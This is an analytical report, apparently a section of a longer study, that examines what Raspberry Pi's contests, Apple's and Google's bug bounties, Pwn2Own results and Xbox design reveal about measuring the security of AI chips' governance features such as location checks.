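In Raspberry Pi's own tests, its team could distinguish a key made entirely of zeros from one made entirely of ones, but couldn't use this to narrow down a realistic key. The company also asked entrants to report any leak they found, even without a complete attack. Such partial results are useful for comparing products because two chips that both resist key extraction may still leak information at very different rates.

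An organiser could learn more by starting from the easiest version. With two defences there are four versions to attack. The hours here are invented:

| Version | Hours of work before the first break |
|---|---|
| Neither defence | 40 |
| Shuffling only | 80 |
| Splitting only | 600 |
| Both defences | None in 3,000 |

In this example, shuffling doubles the attacker's effort when it is the only defence, but multiplies it at least fivefold when added to splitting. Testing only the full version and one easier version would miss this difference. The undefended version also shows whether anyone capable took part. If nobody breaks it, the survival of the other versions is very little evidence that they are secure.

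Raspberry Pi eased its challenge about six months after entrants could start studying the code. It removed several kinds of randomisation at once and supplied an emulator so that people could work without lab equipment. If someone broke the eased version, experience or better tools could therefore explain it as easily as the missing randomisation. Opening all the versions on the same day would avoid most of this problem, though the organiser might have to pay four prizes.

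## Apple's research iPhones, bounty and inspectable servers

Apple lends selected outsiders an iPhone on which they can switch off many of the protections that customers' phones enforce. They keep this access after an update, so they can continue studying the phone's inner layers even once Apple has fixed every flaw they know of. In contrast, an update cut short the examination of Azure Sphere by closing the researchers' way into its inner layers.

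Apple also runs one of the highest-paying bug bounties and publishes the software of its AI servers for inspection. Apple chooses the targets and sets the rewards in all of these programmes, and it decides who may borrow a research iPhone.

### The Security Research Device

Apple describes the Security Research Device as a "specially fused" iPhone. Fuses are tiny switches in a chip that the factory can set only once, and on this model they let the phone run software that an ordinary iPhone would block. Researchers get a shell (a command line for controlling the phone) and can run any program with any permissions and replace the kernel. On the iPhone 14 Pro version, Apple also let them install their own firmware for two components that protect the phone's memory and control which code it can run.

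The loan lasts 12 months and is renewable. The phone remains Apple's property, must stay on the borrower's premises and may be used only by people Apple has authorised. Applicants need a record of finding security flaws in Apple's or other modern platforms. They must be adults in an eligible country and can't have worked for Apple in the past year. Borrowers may study every part of the iPhone and iOS except Apple Pay and other companies' apps.

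Anyone who uses one of Apple's research iPhones to find or even confirm a flaw has to report it to Apple promptly, so a borrower who follows the terms can't wait for a higher reward or sell the flaw to a broker. This makes a lack of reports from borrowers easier to interpret than a lack of reports from researchers in general, although people who want to sell their work are unlikely to apply.

The 2026 programme lent out the iPhone 17, which has Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a hardware protection against attacks that exploit memory errors. Applications for the next round closed on 30 October 2026, presumably for loans in 2027.

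On an ordinary iPhone, someone who wants to study the kernel first needs working attacks on the layers around it. The research device removes the need for these attacks, so the same reward can attract more people, but a real attacker still has to develop them. Suppose a kernel flaw takes 200 hours to find on a research device, and reaching it from a website on a customer's phone takes another 800. At the assumed $150 an hour, the full attack would cost $150,000 to develop, but an estimate based only on the research device would be $30,000.

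The device is also poorly suited to testing two kinds of attack that the owner of an AI chip would try. Its fuses lift some restrictions, such as the check that stops an ordinary iPhone from starting an unapproved kernel, so researchers can't use it to test attacks on those restrictions. It is also a poor target for fault injection because it is borrowed, and fault injection may require opening the chip and can easily ruin it.

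By October 2023, researchers who borrowed Apple's research iPhones had found 130 serious flaws since the programme began in 2019. Apple had rewarded more than 100 of their reports, with a median award of nearly $18,000, or about 120 hours' pay. Apple didn't say how many phones it had lent or how long people had worked on them, so the count can't be compared with another vendor's.

### The bounty after November 2025

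Apple opened its bounty to the public in 2020. By October 2025 it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each, and several reports had earned $500,000 (Apple's announcement mentions none that earned more). No later total seems to be public. The maximum awards rose in November 2025:

| Type of attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
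| Remote, after one click by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
| By radio, from close to the phone | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From an app that escapes its restrictions | $150,000 | $500,000 |

To earn the $2 million, an attack must start with no more than a detail such as the victim's phone number and end with control of the kernel. Apple adds 50% for flaws in new beta software and 100% for attacks that get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the phone's functions to give attackers fewer ways in. An attack that qualified for both would earn $5 million, and Apple can add a further bonus at its discretion. Apple told reporters that such an award was possible in theory but neither easy nor likely, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Bug Bounty Update*.

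Apple said its defences had made research more time-consuming, but also that it wanted to steer people towards the kind of attack that spyware companies sell, so the new maximum doesn't mean that iPhones became twice as hard to attack. It put the development cost of such spyware at "millions of dollars", which is plausible, but Apple benefits if the figure sounds high. The exploit broker Crowdfense had advertised at least $5 million for iOS attacks the year before, so an unclaimed $2 million reward would be weak evidence that an attack costs more than that to develop.

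Apple's physical-access award is for extracting sensitive data from a locked device. That fits a thief with a stolen phone better than an owner who wants to remove restrictions from their own. Owners could qualify in another category, for example by taking over the kernel from an app, but Apple's rules require a potential "real-world threat to users". A flaw in an AI chip's location check would mainly undermine a government regulation, so a chip vendor that copied Apple's wording might have grounds to reject the reports a regulator most needs.

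Small differences in an award's wording can also change what it means when nobody claims it. Gatekeeper, which checks apps downloaded to a Mac, had been part of the bounty since 2020. Apple offered $100,000 for a complete bypass "with no user interaction" and said nobody had ever reported one. In *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program*, the Mac developer Michael Tsai published the objection that Gatekeeper acts only when a user opens something, so an attack that met this condition would be worth far more. Apple's current list asks for a bypass that needs only the usual steps for opening a downloaded app. The old condition may explain the five years without a report as much as Gatekeeper's strength does.

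### Target Flags

Apple introduced Target Flags together with the higher awards, to settle how far an attack got. Each time a device starts, its operating system picks random numbers and stores them where every program can read them. The researcher then makes the attacked program use one of these numbers in a way that requires the claimed level of control. The program crashes, and the crash log contains the proof. Apple distinguishes three levels, each of which a researcher can demonstrate in an ordinary program or in the kernel:

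| Level of control | What the crash log shows |
|---|---|
| Register control | The random value is in one of the processor's registers |
| Reading or writing anywhere in memory | The program tried to read from or write to the random address |
| Code execution | The program tried to run code at the random address |

Another flag is in the database that records which apps may use data such as the owner's photos. Changing it proves that the attacker can alter the database, but the flag itself grants no permissions.

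Researchers who capture a flag get a decision on their award as soon as Apple confirms the report, without waiting for a fix. Even with flags, Apple still has to judge whether a crash could plausibly lead to a real attack. In some cases, it pays part of the award for partial control of a register.

Raspberry Pi's contest had only one such marker, the secret in the chip's memory, so the results didn't show whether any attacker got halfway. Graded flags would record that progress. If two AI chips both survived a contest, but attackers gained register control on one within a week and made no progress on the other, a regulator would have some reason to prefer the second. The organiser would have to define the flags the same way for every chip and publish when people captured them. Apple doesn't appear to publish capture times for its own products.

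Both of Apple's flags are in the operating system, so neither can show that someone extracted a key from the chip or got past secure boot. For an AI chip, flags for those two attacks would be the most useful to add.

### Reports and breaks in 2026

AI tools changed how many flaws Apple heard about in 2026. In June, Apple limited the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, because people were sending many AI-generated reports about flaws that often didn't exist (MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs as it struggles to keep pace* (2026), summarising the *Financial Times*). The limit also delayed reports of real flaws. Bynario, a seven-person Italian company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks.

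One of Bynario's attacks could turn limited screen-sharing access into full control of a Mac. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) puts its black-market value at up to $200,000, twice the largest award Apple lists for macOS-only flaws. MIE would not have stopped the attack, because it didn't rely on a memory error. Apple replied that researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time, and said it was in contact with Bynario and reviewing its reports.

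Bynario sent Apple eight reports in all of 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). If all seven staff worked full time for the three weeks in 2026, they spent about 840 hours, or 17 hours per bug, though Apple had yet to confirm most of the bugs. Researchers can therefore find many more bugs per hour than they could a year earlier, at least for this kind of flaw. A regulator can't fairly compare one vendor's bounty results from 2025 with another's from 2026, even if both vendors record the hours.

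The hours also vary widely from flaw to flaw. Ilya Andr, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, said that his reports to Apple took more than 70 hours each on average, ranging from about two hours to about 240 (Rambler's *Российские айтишники помогли Apple*). At $150 an hour, that is $300 to $36,000 of labour per report. He had sent about 50 reports by the time Apple began answering him quickly. At his average, those took some 3,500 hours, more than a quarter of the time all participants together logged in DARPA's bounty. The total for all researchers working on Apple's products must be far larger, but nobody outside Apple can estimate it.

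On 16 October 2026, at a conference in Paris, the security company Calif took full control of an iPhone 18 Pro despite MIE, and the control survived a restart. A week later it did the same to the iPhone Duo, on the day that phone went on sale. On 26 October Apple fixed most of the flaws Calif had used, in an update that closed 163 flaws in total, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026).

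Apple credited Calif for the bugs, but there is no public sign that it paid a bounty. Under its rules, Apple does not pay for flaws that a researcher discloses before they are fixed, and it is unclear whether a public demonstration without technical details counts as disclosure. Someone who judged the iPhone's security by awards alone could have missed this break, just as the record of Raspberry Pi's contests omits Plin's attack on the revised chip.

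In November, Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Calif had together used OpenAI's new security model to find flaws in almost every Apple product line and build an attack that removes Lockdown Mode's protection. Apple thanked OpenAI and, according to Calif, fixed many of the bugs as soon as it learned of them. The report doesn't include the hours spent or any bounties awarded.

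### Disputes over payment

Some researchers have stopped reporting to Apple because they don't trust it to pay. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects their complaints. The researchers who publish as Mysk reported a macOS flaw in October 2025, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Apple told them their report was a duplicate and paid them nothing. Mysk found it hard to believe that two people had independently reported a flaw present in all earlier versions of macOS at about the same time, and said it would send no more reports through the bounty.

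Another researcher, Lior Halphon, received his payment and credit only after complaining in public, though he blamed disorganisation rather than bad faith. In November, a researcher known as dawgyg called the bounty "by far the worst program I've ever hacked on" and promised to publish everything from four months of work.

Under Apple's published rules, only the first complete report of a flaw earns an award, and a researcher who disagrees has three weeks to ask for a reassessment. Target Flags should reduce arguments over severity, but they can't show who reported first. Andr used to wait between two weeks and a month for a reply, but Apple now answers him within an hour or two.

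Apple's explanation to Mysk may well be true. AI tools probably make it more common for several people to find the same flaw, and Mediasat mentions that researchers at another company, Wiz, independently found some of the bugs that Calif found in other software. But only Apple can see when each report arrived. An independent party that recorded the time of every report, as in Schechter's proposal, could settle such disputes without revealing the flaws.

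The disputes also make an unclaimed award weaker evidence, because the lower bound it supports falls as researchers' chance of being paid falls. Two vendors could offer the same award for the same break and still get different results if researchers trust one of them more to pay.

### Private Cloud Compute

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers with Apple-designed chips, to handle AI requests that need more computing power than a phone has. A user who sends private data there has much the same problem as a government that wants a truthful report from an AI chip abroad, because both depend on a signed statement from a machine in somebody else's possession.

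Apple's solution works as follows:

1. Apple publishes the software image for each release that the servers run and enters its cryptographic fingerprint in a public log. Nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving evidence.
2. Each server attests to the fingerprint of the software it has started.
3. The user's device encrypts a request so that only servers whose fingerprints appear in the log can read it.

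Outsiders can download an image, check its fingerprint against the log and look for flaws in the software. They can also run it on a Mac in a research environment that Apple provides. The bounty covers the system too:

| Attacker's starting point | Result | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Runs own code with any permissions | $1 million |
| Remote | Obtains a user's request data | $250,000 |
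| Privileged position on the network | Obtains a user's request data | $150,000 |
| Privileged position on the network | Runs code the server has not attested to | $100,000 |
| Apple's own configuration mistake | Data leaks | $50,000 |

Of these attacks, running unattested code comes closest to defeating a governance feature, and Apple offers a tenth of its top award for it. Apple lists no award for an attack by someone who can open the server, as the owner of an AI chip could.

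The published software doesn't show whether the hardware behaves as Apple says. Outsiders have to trust that the chip measures its software accurately, that its signing key has never been copied, that Apple hasn't approved a key for an imitation server and that nobody has modified the machine. The research environment imitates the server in software, so it has no supply voltage to disturb and no radio emissions to record. Apple may inspect its hardware carefully, but outsiders can't buy a server and repeat the inspection.

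A chip can also have features that outsiders don't know about. The security company Kaspersky investigated a real attack on iPhones in which the attackers used one hardware feature of Apple's chip to get past another that protected the kernel's memory. Kaspersky's researchers analyzed almost all of the rest of the attack but could not fully explain this flaw. Reading a server's published software image would not reveal a chip feature that the server's normal software never used.

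A regulator could still use much of this design for AI chips. A public log of approved firmware would let anyone check that a vendor wasn't secretly supplying a weaker version to some customers, provided the chip's attestation was reliable. Testing the attestation requires real chips, including some that researchers are allowed to destroy.

### Google's Titan M

Google's Titan M is a separate security chip in Pixel phones, where it supports secure boot. The chip family has been through both a bounty and laboratory certification, but the evidence comes from different generations:

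| Chip | Phones | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Titan M | Pixel 3 to Pixel 5 | Bounty of up to $1 million; broken in 2022 |
| Titan M2 | Pixel 6 onwards | Apparently the chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 in 2022; bounty of up to $1.5 million in 2026 |
| Titan M3 | Pixel 11 | Announced in August 2026 (Privacy Guides' *Google Announced the Pixel 11 With Their New Titan M3* (2026)) |

Researchers at the French company Quarkslab broke the original chip. Their paper *2021: A Titan M Odyssey* (2021) noted that Google had promised to publish the firmware's source code but hadn't done so. They therefore ran the firmware in an emulator and fed it many malformed inputs until it misbehaved. Quarkslab's *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* describes how they used one of the flaws they found to run their own code on the chip.

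Google fixed the flaw in June 2022 and paid $75,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Google's Titan M Chip Earns Researchers $75,000* (2022). A Hacker News commenter wrote that Google had initially offered $10,000.

Quarkslab had taken over the chip, but Google paid it $75,000, less than a tenth of the advertised maximum. Google reserved the $1 million for an attack that starts remotely, needs no action by the user and persists on the chip. It classed Quarkslab's flaw as an escalation of privilege, which means the attacker starts with some access and gains more. The owner of an AI chip already has that access, so $75,000 is the more relevant price for a governance feature. Even if nobody had claimed the $1 million, that would not have shown that the chip could resist an attack like Quarkslab's.

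On 28 July 2022, TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified Google's Titan H1D3 chip at AVA_VAN.5. This chip appears to be the Titan M2, so the break of the older chip doesn't count against the certificate. The lack of a similarly famous break of the M2 doesn't show that certification made it stronger, because the M2 is also newer and fewer people may have tried to break it.

In 2026, Google raised the top award to $1.5 million for a remote and persistent attack on the M2. The same attack without persistence earns half as much (Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*). Google said it revised its awards partly because AI plays a growing role in finding flaws, and that it wanted to reward real-world impact over volume (ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026). As with Apple, the increase reflects the vendor's priorities as well as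 the chip's strength.

A buyer can't use these figures to judge whether Apple's or Google's phones are harder to break. Apple offers $2 million for taking over the kernel, while Google offers $1.5 million for taking over a separate security chip. Google has paid out more than $81 million since 2010, including $17.1 million in 2025 (TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*), but that total covers a longer period and a different range of products than Apple's $35 million does.

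The certificates don't show which phone's hardware is more secure either. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* compares the Titan certificate, at assurance level EAL4+, with one for an Apple product at EAL2+. These levels mainly describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined each product's design and development, and the two products aren't equivalent. To compare the phones, an organiser independent of both companies would have to offer the same award for the same break on each.

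## Pwn2Own: many vendors attacked under one set of rules

Apple and Google each set the rules and prices of their own bounties, so nobody can use the results to compare their phones. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest now in its 19th year, puts products from many vendors on one list under a single organiser's rules. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), belongs to the security company Trend Micro and also buys flaws from researchers year-round. In 2026 it held a contest on cars and chargers in Tokyo in January and one mostly on business software in Berlin in May. It scheduled a third, on phones, office equipment and AI software, for October in Cork.

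### From registration to patch

Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, the Berlin contest worked like this:

1. ZDI publishes a list of targets, with a prize for each, about two months ahead. Vendors know that their product is on the list, but not which flaws the contestants have found.
2. Teams develop their attacks in their own time and register at least a week before the event, with a form for each target. A team can attack each target only once.
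3. A random draw on the eve of the contest decides the order.
4. Each team gets three attempts of ten minutes against a fully patched copy of the product, and has to run code of its own on it.
5. A successful team hands over the working attack and a paper explaining it. If the vendor or ZDI already knew one of the flaws, or another team has already shown it, the entry is a collision and earns less.
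6. ZDI passes the flaws to the vendor, which has 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes the details, according to Trend Micro.

Contestants use the ten minutes only to demonstrate an attack that may have taken months to develop. ZDI doesn't publish the development time, and the rules don't require contestants to report their hours or equipment costs.

The first team to break a target wins the full prize, and later teams earn less even if they use different flaws. In Berlin, five teams took full control of Windows 11 from an ordinary user's account, each with new flaws. They earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500, in the order of the draw, but each got three points towards the overall title. ZDI keeps the points constant so that a team with an unlucky draw can still win, according to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026) by Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness.

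Points are therefore a better guide than money to how many separate attacks a product suffered. But they do not measure difficulty, because ZDI awards roughly one point for every $10,000 of the listed prize.

The falling prizes also affect what an unclaimed prize means. A team that expected four equally good rivals on Windows 11 would have estimated its average winnings at $15,000, half the listed prize. If nobody had entered, the result would have suggested a cost above $15,000, rather than above $30,000.

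### Two contests in 2026

| | Automotive, January | Berlin, May |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled entries | 73 | 49 |
| New flaws | 76 | 47 |
| Total paid | $1,047,000 | $1,298,250 |
| Average per new flaw | about $13,800 | about $27,600 |

ZDI paid twice as much for the average flaw in Berlin, mostly because it sets different prizes for different targets. It offered $20,000 for a car's infotainment system and $200,000 for Microsoft's Exchange mail server.

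*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists 49 scheduled entries. Teams withdrew five of them, and another eight failed on stage. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) also reports the eight failures. The other 36 entries succeeded, though ten of them involved a collision.

### Six brands of car charger

Electric-car chargers allow a better comparison of vendors than most products at Pwn2Own. Six brands drew entries at the Automotive contest, and five of them had the same basic prize of $40,000. Contestants could earn $10,000 more by also manipulating the signals between charger and car. The sixth brand, Alpitronic, supplied a fast charger with a prize of $60,000 if its door was closed and $40,000 if it was open.

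The table combines the schedule in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) with the results Childs posted each day. In the table, a collision is any working attack that relied on at least one already known flaw.

| Charger | Entries | Worked, no collision | Worked, with a collision | Failed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzl-E Smart 40A | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 | $177,500 |
| Phoenix Contact CHARX | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | $181,000 |
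| Autel MaxiCharger | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | $126,750 |
| ChargePoint Home Flex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $116,750 |
| Alpitronic HYC50 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | $140,000 |
| Emporia Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |
| Tesla and Ford | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Thirty of the 35 attacks on chargers worked. This success rate is weak evidence of how secure the chargers are, because a team normally registers only when it has an attack that works or nearly works. A team that spent two months on the Emporia charger and gave up would not appear in the table. The single failed attack on the Emporia is unremarkable, since one in seven charger attacks failed.

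Ranking the vendors by payments works no better. Phoenix Contact did worst by total paid, although the Grizzl-E drew nearly twice as many entries. The results for the Autel charger show how much payments depend on the draw for the order of attempts. The team Fuzzware.io attacked it first and earned $50,000. Later the same day, Team DDOS attacked it with flaws that Fuzzware.io had already used, and earned $10,000. If Team DDOS had gone first, it would have earned most or all of the $50,000.

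Schechter's upper bound, the lowest price at which somebody sold a new attack, has the same problem. It is $10,000 for the Grizzl-E, $20,000 each for Phoenix Contact and Alpitronic, and $30,000 each for Autel and ChargePoint. The $10,000 went to a team that happened to be among the last to attack the Grizzl-E, when it had already done the work and would presumably have accepted whatever prize was left. The bounds differ mainly because of the number of earlier entries and the add-on prizes.

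The number of entries is more informative. Twelve teams chose the Grizzl-E and one chose the Emporia, for the same prize. If both had been equally attractive, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. A team enters when it expects the prize to cover the time and money it spends, so the Grizzl-E probably took less of both to attack, or at least looked as if it would. But this may have nothing to do with its defences. The Grizzl-E may have been easier to buy, its software may have been easier to download, or more teams may have already owned one.

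Fuzzware.io, which won the contest, attacked all six brands and failed only against the Emporia. This is close to an equal-effort test, because the team's skill and equipment were the same each time, and it is the best evidence in the table that the Emporia might be harder to break. The evidence would be much stronger if anyone knew how long the team spent on each charger. A single failure in a 30-minute slot can also come from an unreliable attack or a bad cable.

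The table shows that small teams competing for tens of thousands of dollars could hack at least five of the six chargers, though it doesn't rank them. If one of those five had needed a million dollars of work, probably no team would have entered against it. A regulator could usefully learn this much about AI chips from a similar contest. Finer comparisons need far more data. As calculated earlier, detecting a twofold difference between two products takes about 70 finds, even with equal hours on each, and the Automotive contest produced 76 across all its targets.

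### One product at two levels of access

Alpitronic's was the only charger with two sets of attack conditions. In "Field Mode" the door stayed shut, and contestants could use the charging plug, the touchscreen or the card reader. In "Lab Mode" they could also use the ports inside, including JTAG, an interface for debugging chips. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) describes both modes.

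One team entered in Field Mode and three in Lab Mode, although Field Mode, with the door closed, carried the higher prize. All four succeeded, each apparently with a single flaw. The attacks on Phoenix Contact's product each used two to six flaws. That product might have had more layers of defence, but six simple flaws can take less time to find than one difficult one.

Offering two levels of access is a good way to find out how much protection an enclosure adds, but Alpitronic had only one entry at one level and three at the other, which is too few to measure it. An organiser would also need to have the same teams try both levels and record how many hours they spent on each.

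### What collisions reveal

Schechter's rising reward works only if different people tend to find the same flaws. Pwn2Own provides much better evidence of this than Ozment's anecdotes. Half of the 30 working charger attacks included a collision, usually because another team had shown the same flaw earlier in the contest. The teams were competing and had reason to keep their findings secret, so most presumably found the flaws independently.

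A flaw that several teams find separately is probably cheap to find, and a smuggler would probably find it too. The Grizzl-E had by far the most collisions, eight out of ten working attacks. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because the tenth attack has many more earlier flaws to collide with than the second. A fairer comparison uses only the first four working attacks on each charger:

| Charger | Collisions among the first four working attacks |
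|---|---|
| Grizzl-E | 3 |
| Autel | 2 |
| Phoenix Contact | 1 |
| ChargePoint | 1 |
| Alpitronic | 0 |

The Grizzl-E still comes out worst, which suggests that it had a few conspicuous flaws. At least two teams exploited its failure to check downloaded code before running it. But the counts are very small, and even if three collisions were distributed at random between the Grizzl-E and Alpitronic chargers, all three would involve the same charger one time in ten.

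Collisions can also help estimate how many flaws a product has. Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate is

total ≈ first catch × second catch / number in both.

Before Team DDOS attacked the Grizzl-E, other teams had apparently shown three different flaws in it. Team DDOS used four, three of them repeats. The estimate is therefore 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 flaws in total.

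That estimate was too low. Over the next two days, according to Childs, another team brought one new flaw and PetoWorks a second, bringing the total to at least six. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but in practice teams keep finding the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so the result is a minimum. It would still be useful to a regulator. If teams attacking one AI chip kept finding the same three flaws, fixing those three would probably make the chip considerably harder to attack. If every team brought a different flaw, as happened with Raspberry Pi's RP2350, fixing the known ones would help much less.

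ZDI uses the word "collision" both when a team repeats another contestant's flaw and when it uses a flaw the vendor already knew about but hadn't fixed. This limits this kind of analysis, because only collisions between contestants give a clean estimate of how often contestants find the same flaws. The number of collisions with flaws the vendor knew about also depends on how quickly the vendor releases patches.

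### The NVIDIA category

The Berlin contest had a category for NVIDIA, with three targets:

| Target | What it does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit | Lets programs in isolated packages, called containers, use a GPU | Wins of $50,000 and $25,000; one failure |
| Megatron Bridge | Helps developers train language models and convert them between formats | Wins of $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000; one collision worth $2,500 |
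| Dynamo | Spreads requests to an AI model across many GPUs | No scheduled entry |

An IBM researcher known as chompie broke out of a container with a single flaw in the Container Toolkit. The security company Interrupt Labs failed against the same target that day, according to Childs, and a two-person team succeeded the next day. All three attacked the same product under the same half-hour limit, so Interrupt Labs' failure is better evidence about its attack than about NVIDIA's defences.

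Three contestants broke Megatron Bridge on the first day, each with a different flaw. On the second day, a team from STAR Labs used a flaw that was already known and received $2,500. Childs records this as a collision, while STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* lists it as a successful exploit. Both descriptions are accurate, but a count of NVIDIA's "hacks" depends on which list one uses.

A listed prize is a poor measure of a product's security. In 2025, researchers from the security company Wiz won $30,000 for breaking the Container Toolkit (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). ZDI listed it at $40,000 in March 2026 and at $50,000 by the draw in May. The prize rose by two-thirds in a year, but nothing in the contest results suggests that the product had become harder to break.

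All three targets are software that runs on the server, so none of these results measures the security of an NVIDIA chip. The Container Toolkit protects a cloud company from a customer who rents part of a machine, but a smuggler owns the machine and doesn't need to break out of a container. Someone who extracted a GPU's attestation key and used it to fake a location report would not have qualified for a prize, because the rules required running code on one of the listed targets. The contest also had no category for AMD's, Intel's or Google's accelerators, so there were no results to compare NVIDIA's with.

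### No prize for defeating a chip's protections

The 31 targets on the Berlin list were browsers, operating systems, servers and other programs, and none was a hardware protection such as secure boot. A contestant could use a known side channel in the server's processor as one step of an attack, but ZDI would treat that step as a known flaw and could pay less.

Alpitronic's Lab Mode came closest to an attack by the charger's owner. But contestants still could not swap the charger's computer module for another, and the successful attacks appear to have exploited ordinary software errors.

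For the Cork contest, the Zero Day Initiative offered $75,000 for taking over a locked iPhone 17 or Pixel 10 through its USB port, but ruled out taking the phone apart. It had also offered prizes for USB attacks on phones in 2025, but nobody entered.

Pwn2Own's format suits software better than hardware. An exploit that works on one fully patched server usually works on another, so a team can bring it to Berlin and run it within ten minutes. Plin's laser attack on the revised RP2350 took days of imaging and needed laboratory equipment that would be hard to bring to a contest. Teams could carry out such attacks in their own laboratories and send in the evidence, as Raspberry Pi's contestants did.

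### Why a target draws no entries

Thirteen of the 31 targets in Berlin had no scheduled entry. They included Google's Chrome browser, Apple's macOS and Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had the highest listed prize at $250,000. Hyper-V may be very hard to break, or people who can break it may know a buyer who pays more.

Contestants often prefer targets with small prizes. At the Automotive contest, 36 of the 73 entries were for infotainment systems at $20,000 each. Nobody tried the QNX or Android Automotive operating systems, although SecurityWeek reported prizes of up to $60,000 in that category. Many teams attacked several infotainment systems and chargers, and it takes less effort to attack a familiar kind of device. A new or unfamiliar product can therefore look secure for a year or two because few people have learned how it works. This would be a serious problem for AI chips, which few outsiders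 can afford to practise on.

Contestants' interest in a product also changes over time. Every charger on the list at earlier contests, including Tesla's, drew at least one entry, but in 2026 nobody attacked Tesla's. Tesla may have improved the charger, or contestants may have used up the flaws they knew of or expected better odds against the Grizzl-E.

Some vendors help pay for the contest. VicOne's *Tesla and Alpitronic Named Title Sponsors for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* names two companies whose products were targets. In Berlin, support from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let ZDI raise the prize for Firecracker to $100,000. AWS develops Firecracker to isolate customers from one another, and no contestant was scheduled to attack it. Nothing suggests that the sponsors bent the rules, and a vendor that pays people to attack its product deserves some credit. But a larger prize for attacking one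 vendor's product makes its results harder to compare with a rival's, and a regulator should not let vendors influence the prizes.

### Entries turned away in Berlin

In 2026 a target could also go without an entry because ZDI had run out of time slots. *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (Security Point Break, 2026) reports that close to 100 entries arrived in the 72 hours before registration closed, and that ZDI turned away researchers with working attacks for the first time in the contest's history. Childs told the site that researchers were using AI tools to find flaws and write the paperwork. Trend Micro confirmed that the contest reached capacity and that ZDI stopped taking entries before the planned deadline.

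One group reportedly had 86 flaws ready in products from NVIDIA, Docker, LiteLLM and others, nearly twice as many as the whole contest produced. Security Point Break had not verified this figure. If it is even roughly right, the lack of an entry against a product is very weak evidence that the product is secure. Docker Engine, for example, had a $60,000 prize and no entry, but the group may have had a working attack on it that ZDI had no time to see.

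The rejections changed the results for the Firefox browser too. A researcher who goes by ggwhyp had hoped to enter an attack that took over a Windows computer from a web page. After ZDI rejected the entry, ggwhyp reported the flaws to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed them in an update released the week of the contest. Childs said the fix broke other contestants' Firefox entries. Teams withdrew two of the three scheduled Firefox entries, and the third failed on stage.

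Firefox therefore finished the contest unbroken, although at least one person could have broken it shortly before. A product can also escape this way when no entries are rejected, because vendors know months ahead that their products are on the list and can release fixes just before the event. These fixes help users, but they mean that the contest tests a product in the week when it is probably at its strongest. Testing the versions that were current on the day ZDI published the targets would avoid this.

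ZDI responded to the overflow by restricting who could enter in Cork. According to Childs's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) and the accompanying rules, it limited the contest to 80 entries, with no more than five per contestant. Contestants also had to have earned at least $15,000 from ZDI, which could offer up to ten places to newcomers at its discretion. The earnings requirement is a reasonable way to keep out poor entries, but it favours people who are already good at finding software flaws. A laboratory that specialises in lasers or power analysis and has never sold anything to ZDI would have to compete for one of the newcomer places.

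## Game consoles attacked by their owners

Pwn2Own offered no prize for defeating a chip's protections, but owners of game consoles have attacked such protections for decades without a prize. Console makers allow only approved software to run. They typically sell the hardware at a loss and earn the money back on games, so copied games threaten their business. As with a governance feature on an AI chip, the attacker owns the device and can open it or ruin a few spares.

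### Microsoft's design for the Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, explained the design publicly six years later. According to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), hackers had opened every earlier console to piracy, and the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 were the first to last nearly six years.

According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), notes from one of Chen's talks, Microsoft assumed that the owner could tap or replace any connection outside the main processor. The processor therefore had to treat everything it read from memory or disk as possibly false. Microsoft trusted only the processor, because its circuits were too small to alter at a reasonable price. It didn't try to stop someone with the expensive analysis tools that chipmakers use.

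Microsoft also aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600. A player who wants a few free games has little reason to pay that much. An AI chip would need a far higher target, since the hypothetical smuggler who makes $5,000 on each diverted chip would pay $600 to defeat its location check.

When the console starts, a small security processor runs the boot ROM, a short program permanently built into the silicon. The boot ROM checks and decrypts the next program, which does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the games. Microsoft can replace all the later programs with an update, but it can't change the boot ROM. It also changes the decryption keys, so an attacker who breaks one version can't automatically read the next, as RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains.

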